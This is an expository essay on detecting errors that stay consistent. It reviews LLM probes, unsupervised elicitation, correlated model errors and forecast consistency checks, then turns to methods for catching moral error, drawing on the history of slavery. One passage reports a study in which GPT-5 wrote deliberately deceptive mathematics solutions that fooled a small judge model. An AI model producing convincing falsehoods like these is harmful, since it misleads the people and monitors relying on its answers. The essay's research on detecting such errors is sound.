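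The researchers tested four kinds of error detector on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The first detector uses the average probability of the words in the answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true". The third is semantic entropy. The fourth is a *probe*, a small program trained on answers that the researchers have marked right or wrong. It learns to recognise errors from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

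The table averages the published scores over the four models and both question sets. A score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
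| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe that learned from the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe that learned from the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does worse on these errors almost by definition, because it measures variation between repeated answers and the researchers selected errors that did not vary. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare repeated answers and still do worse. The probes do best, but they were trained with an answer key, so their success does not show that a model could find its own errors without help.

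Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half. Careful reflection may also raise the self-consistent share of a person's errors. The error counts come from short factual questions and from models much weaker than the best ones of 2026.

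The second model in the table reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe examines the second model's activations. This helped because models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6 percent of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made.

The size of the second model mattered more than its family. On science questions answered by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe alone scored 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.836 with a Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. With second models of about 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 for the Qwen and 0.879 for the Llama. The best setting for the large Qwen used none of the original model's activations, so much of the gain may come from using a model that is more likely to answer correctly.

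### Repetition as a measure of confidence

Many automated systems accept an answer if a model gives it repeatedly. Ding (2026) tested this practice in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* by analysing 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest came from a mathematics competition.

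Repetition and accuracy were positively correlated, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer was wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52 percent of all cases, so strong repetition was only a weak reason to trust an answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and repeated itself less.

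Participants worded their prompts differently, which helps to distinguish persistent errors from those caused by a particular wording. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, every participant who tried the question on GPT-4.1 got confident wrong answers, compared with 14 percent for the mini model. Asking the mini model to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its highly repeated answers from 39 to 28 percent.

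Other work supports the distinction between varying and consistent errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude that detection methods detect consistency, not correctness. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that confidently repeated errors form a separate group that differs from model to model. These errors are harder to detect both by comparing runs and by following how an answer develops within a single run. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes missing knowledge, which spreads a model's probability over several answers, from wrong knowledge, which can produce the same confident answer every time. For wrong knowledge, it recommends checking the answer against outside evidence.

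### A search for truth inside the model

A model may represent the right answer internally even when it gives a wrong one, for example because it is imitating a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find this information without an answer key, using the rule that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

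Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each and subtracts the average for all the "yes" statements or all the "no" statements, so that the final word itself matters less. A probe then converts the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ for the "yes" statement and *p*⁻ for the "no" statement. The method adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

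[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give none.

On ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for their tendency to favour one answer, averaged 67.2 percent, and probes trained on correct answers averaged 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the activations can contain information about the right answer that the output lacks.

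However, the rule of negation cannot show which of the probe's two groups is the true one, because reversing every answer satisfies the rule equally well. Similarly, three judges who are usually wrong can agree as often as three who are usually right. Burns and colleagues used the answer key to choose the more accurate way to label the groups. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without a key, since such a statement is true only if both its parts are.

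Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Take any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The penalty is then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0 + 0,

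because *h* cancels in the first term and one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. No probe can do better, so a probe for even numbers of letters satisfies the test as well as a probe for truth.

The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 on a question, and we want the opposite answer. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the mismatch at 0.1. If the penalty is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike, the total is also unchanged. Anyone can therefore turn a probe into one for any other property by reversing its answers on selected questions, without changing the total. The proof resembles the story of Anna and Beth, in which exchanging two names produced an equally coherent story with a different culprit.

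The theorems do not establish which property a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search distinguished Banana from Shed perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

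In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might instead have been detecting only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the statement.

A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the text the model had to classify. Instead, earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the answer Alice would have given on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. Two simpler methods were mostly unaffected, although the activations were still visibly grouped by topic.

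One of these simpler methods finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without requiring consistency. It made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. The negation rule therefore seems to have contributed little, and the probes mainly found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

More rules of logic might exclude Banana and Shed. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these rules would exclude other people's beliefs, because representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text. A coherent set of such beliefs satisfies the same rules as the truth.

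### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a more demanding kind of coherence. Their method labels a large set of claims true or false so that a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

*U* = α Σ log *P*(label *i* | claim *i* and all other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions),

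where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The program starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests", along with their opposites, can be labelled in four ways without contradiction. Labels that favour honesty in both cases form a coherent set, but so do labels that favour dishonesty in both. The honest labels score higher only because the pretrained model assigns them a higher probability.

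The results were much better than those of contrast-consistent search. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from each source. The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for the third.

| Task | Labels from mutual prediction | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
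| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The method was right about 80 percent of the time at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which people were right 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work with the answers removed from the files, and one of them replicated it with separate code. They also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

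The method also lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when all its starting labels were wrong. The program can correct this kind of flawed starting point because it can revise the labels, and the pretrained model usually favours better ones. But the pretrained model is also part of the starting point, and the program never revises it. To show this limit, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Nothing the pretrained model had learned about good poems corresponded to that preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

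Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such successes by treating the pretrained model as a prior. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the model assigns to the whole set. They prove that, when some labels are available, a certain accuracy guarantee is strongest if the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the correct answers. The guarantee covers the worst case, and they don't claim that coherence beats other methods in typical cases.

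In one of their examples, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent are split equally among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on burgers and ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, and so the most coherent. But 35 percent of people put mustard on burgers, and 35 percent put ketchup on fries. Someone guessing a random person's two sauces would average 0.6 correct answers by choosing mayonnaise for both, and 0.7 by choosing mustard and ketchup. Maximising coherence can therefore reduce the average number of correct answers, even with a perfect prior.

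Qiu and colleagues also show that coherence can expose false answers that look good individually. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A very small model, used as a judge, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one alone. But they fitted less well with other solutions on the same topic, which was a better way to identify them. Solutions based on one wrong textbook could all fit together, so Qiu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that an answer optimised to be plausible across many contexts would have to be truthful. They acknowledge that they tested only deception produced on request.

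Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this general kind on less favorable data, including a method related to mutual prediction that needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, almost every method sorted political statements by political leaning, although the prompt was about whether they were factually correct. Combining many probes helped in some tests but not in others.

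### The same mistakes in different models

A second model can expose an error only if it does not make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another collection of questions, usually with ten options, 349 models were compared, and the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

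These percentages are compatible with the 9.6 percent that Tan and colleagues found. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, and a short list of options makes it easier to choose the same wrong answer. The 9.6 percent is a share of all the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error, including those the other model answered correctly.

More recent studies also find that models share mistakes. Ding compared GPT and Claude models three times, and in the two comparisons involving the smaller models, they picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model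 was right on 98.4 percent, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Without an answer key, users would not have known which model was best.

Shared mistakes also distort evaluations in which one model grades another's answers. The judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, in addition to the effect of shared errors on accuracy estimates made without an answer key.

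### Checks on forecasts

Researchers can't compare a model's forecast with the outcome when the model makes it, but they can immediately compare it with the model's other forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a set of such checks. Four of them require the following, where F(*P*) is the probability that the model gives to an event *P*.

| Check | Requirement | A model that always says 0.5 |
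|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(*P*) + F(not *P*) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(*P*) = F(*Q*) if *P* and *Q* mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | F(*P*) ≤ F(*Q*) if *P* implies *Q* | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| And/or | F(*P*) + F(*Q*) = F(*P* or *Q*) + F(*P* and *Q*) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every question passes all four checks. A check on conditional forecasts would catch it, because F(*P*) multiplied by F(*Q* if *P*) should equal F(*P* and *Q*), but the model's product is 0.25 and its forecast for *P* and *Q* is 0.5. No check of this kind would catch a model that treated a consistent novel as a record of the future and gave every event in it a probability of 1.

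As with the inconsistent credences about rain, failing a consistency check guarantees that a model is inaccurate somewhere, but passing every check doesn't limit how wrong it can be. More consistent models may still tend to be more accurate, as is true to some extent of human forecasters, but showing this requires comparing the models' forecasts with outcomes.

### Questions without known answers

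The successes reported here relied on an answer key. Tan and colleagues needed one to train their probes, and Burns and colleagues needed one to decide which group of answers was true. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of common misconceptions varied with reasonable changes to the prompt, with no principled way to choose the best wording.

The answer key also helps to decide when to stop. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a small model improved its answers to mathematics problems from 25 to 36 percent correct over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46 percent and came about halfway through. Part of the gap between 36 and 46 percent comes from selecting the highest of 40 varying scores, but Qiu and colleagues also warn that the pursuit of coherence can go too far. They recommend stopping when accuracy or another desired property begins to decline, but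 nobody could measure that decline for moral questions.

These methods also do not reliably recognise when a question lacks an agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about how society should be. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. Every method they tested, except those given extra information, was about equally confident about both. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods precisely where they had no labels.

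The error rates are also hard to generalize. Researchers can build a test only from questions that people have already settled, and the texts that models learn from probably discuss many of those answers. A model can then distinguish a misconception from the truth partly because people have written about the difference. If nearly all those texts share a moral error, the model has no comparable correction to learn from. Qiu and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since their guarantee disappears when the new questions have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

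They still argue that a good prior makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, and that new observations expose others. Their example is slavery, whose defence conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea was a moral principle, not an observation like the ground surveys that corrected estimates of the speed of light. People could resolve the conflict by giving up either side, and some American defenders of slavery denied that all men are created equal.

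## What could warn a reflection that it began in the wrong place?

People who have no answer key for their moral conclusions can still test the process that produced them, for example by planting errors in the material they are examining and counting how many they catch.

### Planting known errors

Software engineers use planted errors to estimate how many original errors remain in a program. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, discuss a method due to Mills, in which someone inserts known errors at random and testers then look for both these and the original errors. Suppose testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 16 original ones. If they found 80 percent of the original errors too, there were 16/0.8 = 20, and 4 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the testers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent,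 which would put the original total between 18 and 24.

GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model* explains that the calculation assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the program also contains 30 errors that come from a misunderstanding of its purpose, and the testers share that misunderstanding. They will find none of the 30. The counts of 40 and 16 stay the same, so the testers will still estimate that 4 errors remain, when the true number is 34.

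In moral inquiry, an organiser could hide fallacies and false statistics in a set of arguments and count how many of them readers notice. But people can plant only errors they recognise. Aristotle could have slipped a faulty syllogism into a treatise on slavery, but he would not have planted the premise that some people are fit only to serve, because he believed it. Readers who miss a simple fallacy will probably miss subtler faults too, so a low score is still a useful warning. A high score, however, shows only that they can find the kinds of error the organiser thought of.

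A related method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Two reviewers search separately, and the estimated total is the product of their two counts divided by the number of errors they both found. Suppose a document contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy error and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, 16.4 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24, although the document contains 40. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software does not fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the method with a correction factor based on experience. To calculate such a factor, moral inquirers would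 need to know how many errors earlier inquiries had missed.

### Changing the starting judgements

People can also test their starting judgements without knowing the right answer, by changing them slightly and seeing whether the conclusion changes. For example, a critical-level view with a threshold of 0.4 values the population of a billion people with a welfare of 0.5 each at plus 100 million, while one with a threshold of 0.6 values it at minus 100 million. Anyone who can't say which threshold is better should not be confident that the population is a good thing.

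Varying the inputs is much less informative when the conclusion doesn't change. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the conduction of heat. In the simplest version of this calculation, the age is proportional to the square of the Earth's starting temperature. Raising that temperature by 10 percent raises the age by 21 percent, so small changes give similar answers. To get from 40 million years to the modern figure of about 4.5 billion, Kelvin would have needed a starting temperature more than ten times as high. All his estimates left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, and varying the numbers he did include could not have revealed the omission.

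A strong bias can even make a conclusion more stable. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, someone with two cruel judgements about the emperor and one decent one ended up with the principle that he may do whatever amuses him. With the same weights, the person doesn't adopt the principle if they leave out either cruel judgement, so a sensitivity test would give a warning. But someone who starts with four cruel judgements of this kind and the same decent one adopts the principle even after leaving out or reversing any one of the five. Any cruel judgement they leave out or reverse comes back, because the principle implies it.

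Larger changes would help, but the person has to choose which ones to try. Someone who varies every judgement they consider doubtful will leave the others unchanged, including any bias they have never doubted.

### Practising on questions with known answers

A method of reflection that fails on questions with known answers should be trusted less on other questions. Ord and colleagues recommend a test of this kind for estimates of catastrophic risk. A model that predicts how often enormous disasters occur may also predict how often small ones do, and researchers can compare the prediction for small disasters with records. But success with small disasters supports the estimate for enormous ones only if both have the same causes. For example, a model that fits fifty years of ordinary river floods may still fail to predict a flood caused by a burst dam.

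Moral theories raise the same difficulty, which Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Wellbeing might consist of pleasant experiences, of getting what one wants, or of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today these theories give similar advice, because money, health and education usually help by all three standards. They would disagree about beings designed to feel constant bliss without knowledge or friends. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to drawing different curves through the same few points. The formulas *x* and *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) give the same results for 0, 1, 2 and 3, but for 10 they give 10 and 5,050. For a similar reason, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* treats present moral agreement as weak evidence that people will agree in future.

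The questions that people have settled are also an unusual sample. Suppose a society makes 100 moral errors and later discovers 60 of them because they conflict with other beliefs or with experience. A method of reflection is then tested on those 60 and catches 54, or 90 percent. If the method works by finding conflicts, it may catch none of the other 40. In that case, it would catch only 54 percent of the society's errors.

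Anyone who tests a method of moral reasoning on the case of slavery today already knows which answer it should give. They may keep making corrections until they get that answer, like the physicists measuring the speed of light, unless they settle on the method first and someone else chooses the cases. Even then, like the judge with a good record of predicting behaviour, they would need a separate reason to think the record carries over to unsettled moral questions.

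### How often societies have been wrong

If nobody can test a method on the questions that matter, people can at least ask how often others in their position were mistaken. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that the author's own society is probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it, because nearly every past society did, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when many Americans took racial segregation for granted.

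This argument judges the past by present values, which could be wrong. But if they are seriously wrong, present society is making a moral mistake, which is what Williams wants to show. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can reject the argument, and Williams says he is writing mainly for people who accept them. Free debate and better knowledge may plausibly have made modern societies less prone to such errors, in which case the past rate is too high for the present, but the improvement would have to be very large to make grave error unlikely.

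His other argument is arithmetical. Suppose someone judges that 15 practices, such as the treatment of prisoners or the response to world poverty, are not catastrophically wrong, and is 95 percent confident in each judgement. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent. Williams thinks the true chance is lower, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude one another. For instance, a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

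The result depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related.

| Relation between the 15 possible mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 75% |
| Independent | 54% |
| One underlying error would cause all of them | 5% |

Every row has the same average number of mistakes, 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. A shared bias therefore makes a record with no mistakes more likely, but if the bias is present, the society is wrong about everything on the list.

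Neither argument shows what the mistake is, and Williams points out that caution alone cannot avoid it. A society that fights fewer wars may avoid unjustified bloodshed but fail to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people find their errors sooner, and institutions that can change course easily. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Flexibility is good advice whatever the error is. Faster progress helps only if good ideas tend to prevail, and a bias in how people judge ideas would also affect which ones they count as progress.

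"No Easy Eutopia" considers how much value one such mistake could destroy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02, so one failure destroys nearly all the value. If the future's value were the average, the same failure would destroy less than a sixth of it. Choosing between multiplying and averaging is also a moral judgement that people could get wrong.

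They add that such failures might not make anyone unhappy. For example, a society might own large numbers of digital beings and treat them as tools, or it might give them the vote and so let them outnumber human voters. The first would be a catastrophe on some moral views, and the second on others, but everyone with power might be content in either case.

### Allowing for flawed arguments

A person can apply the same kind of doubt to a single argument. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, Ord and colleagues point out, this is really its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

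P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance of both is one in a million, so the total probability of disaster is about a thousand times the experts' figure. This correction matters most for extreme figures. The same doubts would have changed an estimate of 10 percent very little.

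The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider in Europe. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the paper argues that the chance of an error in the safety assessment, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred, accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk.

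The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone examining the evidence would be living on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. So critics can sometimes discover by reasoning alone that a check would have come out the same way whether or not the conclusion was true.

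One objection to the formula is that a flaw could just as easily have led the experts to overestimate the danger. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate probabilities, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even if it had a 90 percent chance of being flawed, someone who had used it to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million should still settle on about one in ten million.

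The formula works for moral arguments too. Suppose an argument makes someone 99.9 percent sure that a practice is harmless. If they think the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and would be 50 percent sure without it, their confidence should fall to 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95 percent. But they have to estimate the chance of a flaw, and the available records cover only flaws that somebody noticed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they treat such rates as a lower limit on serious errors. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years, and the mistake would not have appeared in any record of known errors during that time.

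A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent.

### The people who were wronged

People a society has wronged may notice errors its thinkers share. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how anyone can tell moral progress from mere change without assuming that their preferred answer is right. She proposes judging how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they reduced a bias, or because they tried living under different rules and learned from the results, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

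Elizabeth Anderson has used the history of slavery to test how well philosophers' usual methods work. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery but thought that most enslaved people should wait decades for their freedom. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because any delay would violate their rights. He agreed that slavery violated rights too, so Anderson concludes that bias influenced his different treatment of the two groups. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would take revenge and that the colonies would collapse.

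Anderson argues that people who can force others to obey tend to confuse what they want with what is right. Her remedy requires that those who suffer under a rule be able to challenge it in ways the powerful cannot ignore, through protest and resistance as well as argument. She compares this to a blind drug trial, which limits how much researchers' hopes affect the results. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than free workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. Anderson regards this as very strong evidence against the claim.

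Black abolitionists also demanded full political and legal rights, correcting their white allies, who tended to see slavery as a matter of cruelty and to offer pity and protection. After emancipation, many white observers thought that freed people who refused to work long hours on plantations were unfit for freedom. Anderson argues that they were using their freedom reasonably, to grow food for their families, recover from injuries and avoid white control. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues in its abstract that societies are more likely to correct such biases when everyone affected can help to design and interpret these experiments.

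Her account of British abolition has met strong objections. The campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Tam points out that most of the campaigners were white Britons, though former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part. Enslaved people in the colonies could not participate equally or directly. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade in Parliament mostly avoided moral arguments and talked about its economic benefits. In Tam's view, people did nothing because their society expected them to go along with the trade, and the campaign succeeded by making abolition a matter of national honour.

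In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown also finds that many people condemned slavery long before they acted against it. He argues that the American Revolution made the campaign possible by dividing the political elite and leading each side to blame the other for slavery. He adds that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) emphasises Protestant activists, who increasingly opposed slavery while other Protestants defended it.

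If Tam and Brown are right, the end of the British slave trade is a poor example of people discovering that their starting judgements were wrong, because most of them already had the right judgement and needed a reason to act on it. But the objections don't affect another part of Anderson's case. In an essay for the Acton Institute, Ryrie reports that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that slavery itself should continue for a time because enslaved people were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. He and Condorcet had both thought seriously about slavery and condemned it, yet both still held this belief. The conduct of people who had escaped, fought in wars or farmed their own land was evidence against it.

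The history of one successful movement also cannot show how reliable movements are. Movements can fail or be reactionary, as the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes in a discussion of Anderson's work. Anderson claims only that conclusions are more reliable after people have worked to counteract the biases of power, and says this "doesn't mean that they're necessarily true."

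### Does this evidence come from outside?

Whether the testimony of wronged people counts as an external check depends on whose reflection it is meant to correct. Slaveholders who discussed slavery among themselves did not control whether people escaped, so the escapes were external to their discussion. If the reflection belongs to the whole society, including the people it enslaved, their resistance is part of that reflection. Moody-Adams takes this broader view in *Making Space for Justice*, where she describes movements such as abolitionism as sources of moral inquiry. On either view, the testimony is useful because the people giving it may not share their listeners' bias.

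The listeners still have to interpret what they hear. In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright classified running away from slavery as a mental illness, which turned each escape into evidence about the person who fled rather than about slavery. Anderson's emphasis on disruption is a partial answer, because a boycott or a strike hurts even people who explain away its message. But disruption only shows how strongly people object, and people with a bad cause can object strongly too.

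How much an objection proves also depends on what morality is. Anderson holds that moral principles are ones that everyone could accept together. On that view, hundreds of thousands of people rejecting the rules they live under counts directly against those rules. For a realist like Williams, their rejection is only evidence that the rules are wrong, although often very good evidence.

The victims of some errors cannot object. Brown compares past attitudes to slavery with present attitudes to eating meat, but neither animals nor people who will live centuries from now can protest today. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even the victims of past injustices often did not see those injustices as wrong, and that future people might design their descendants to be satisfied with much less than they could have had.
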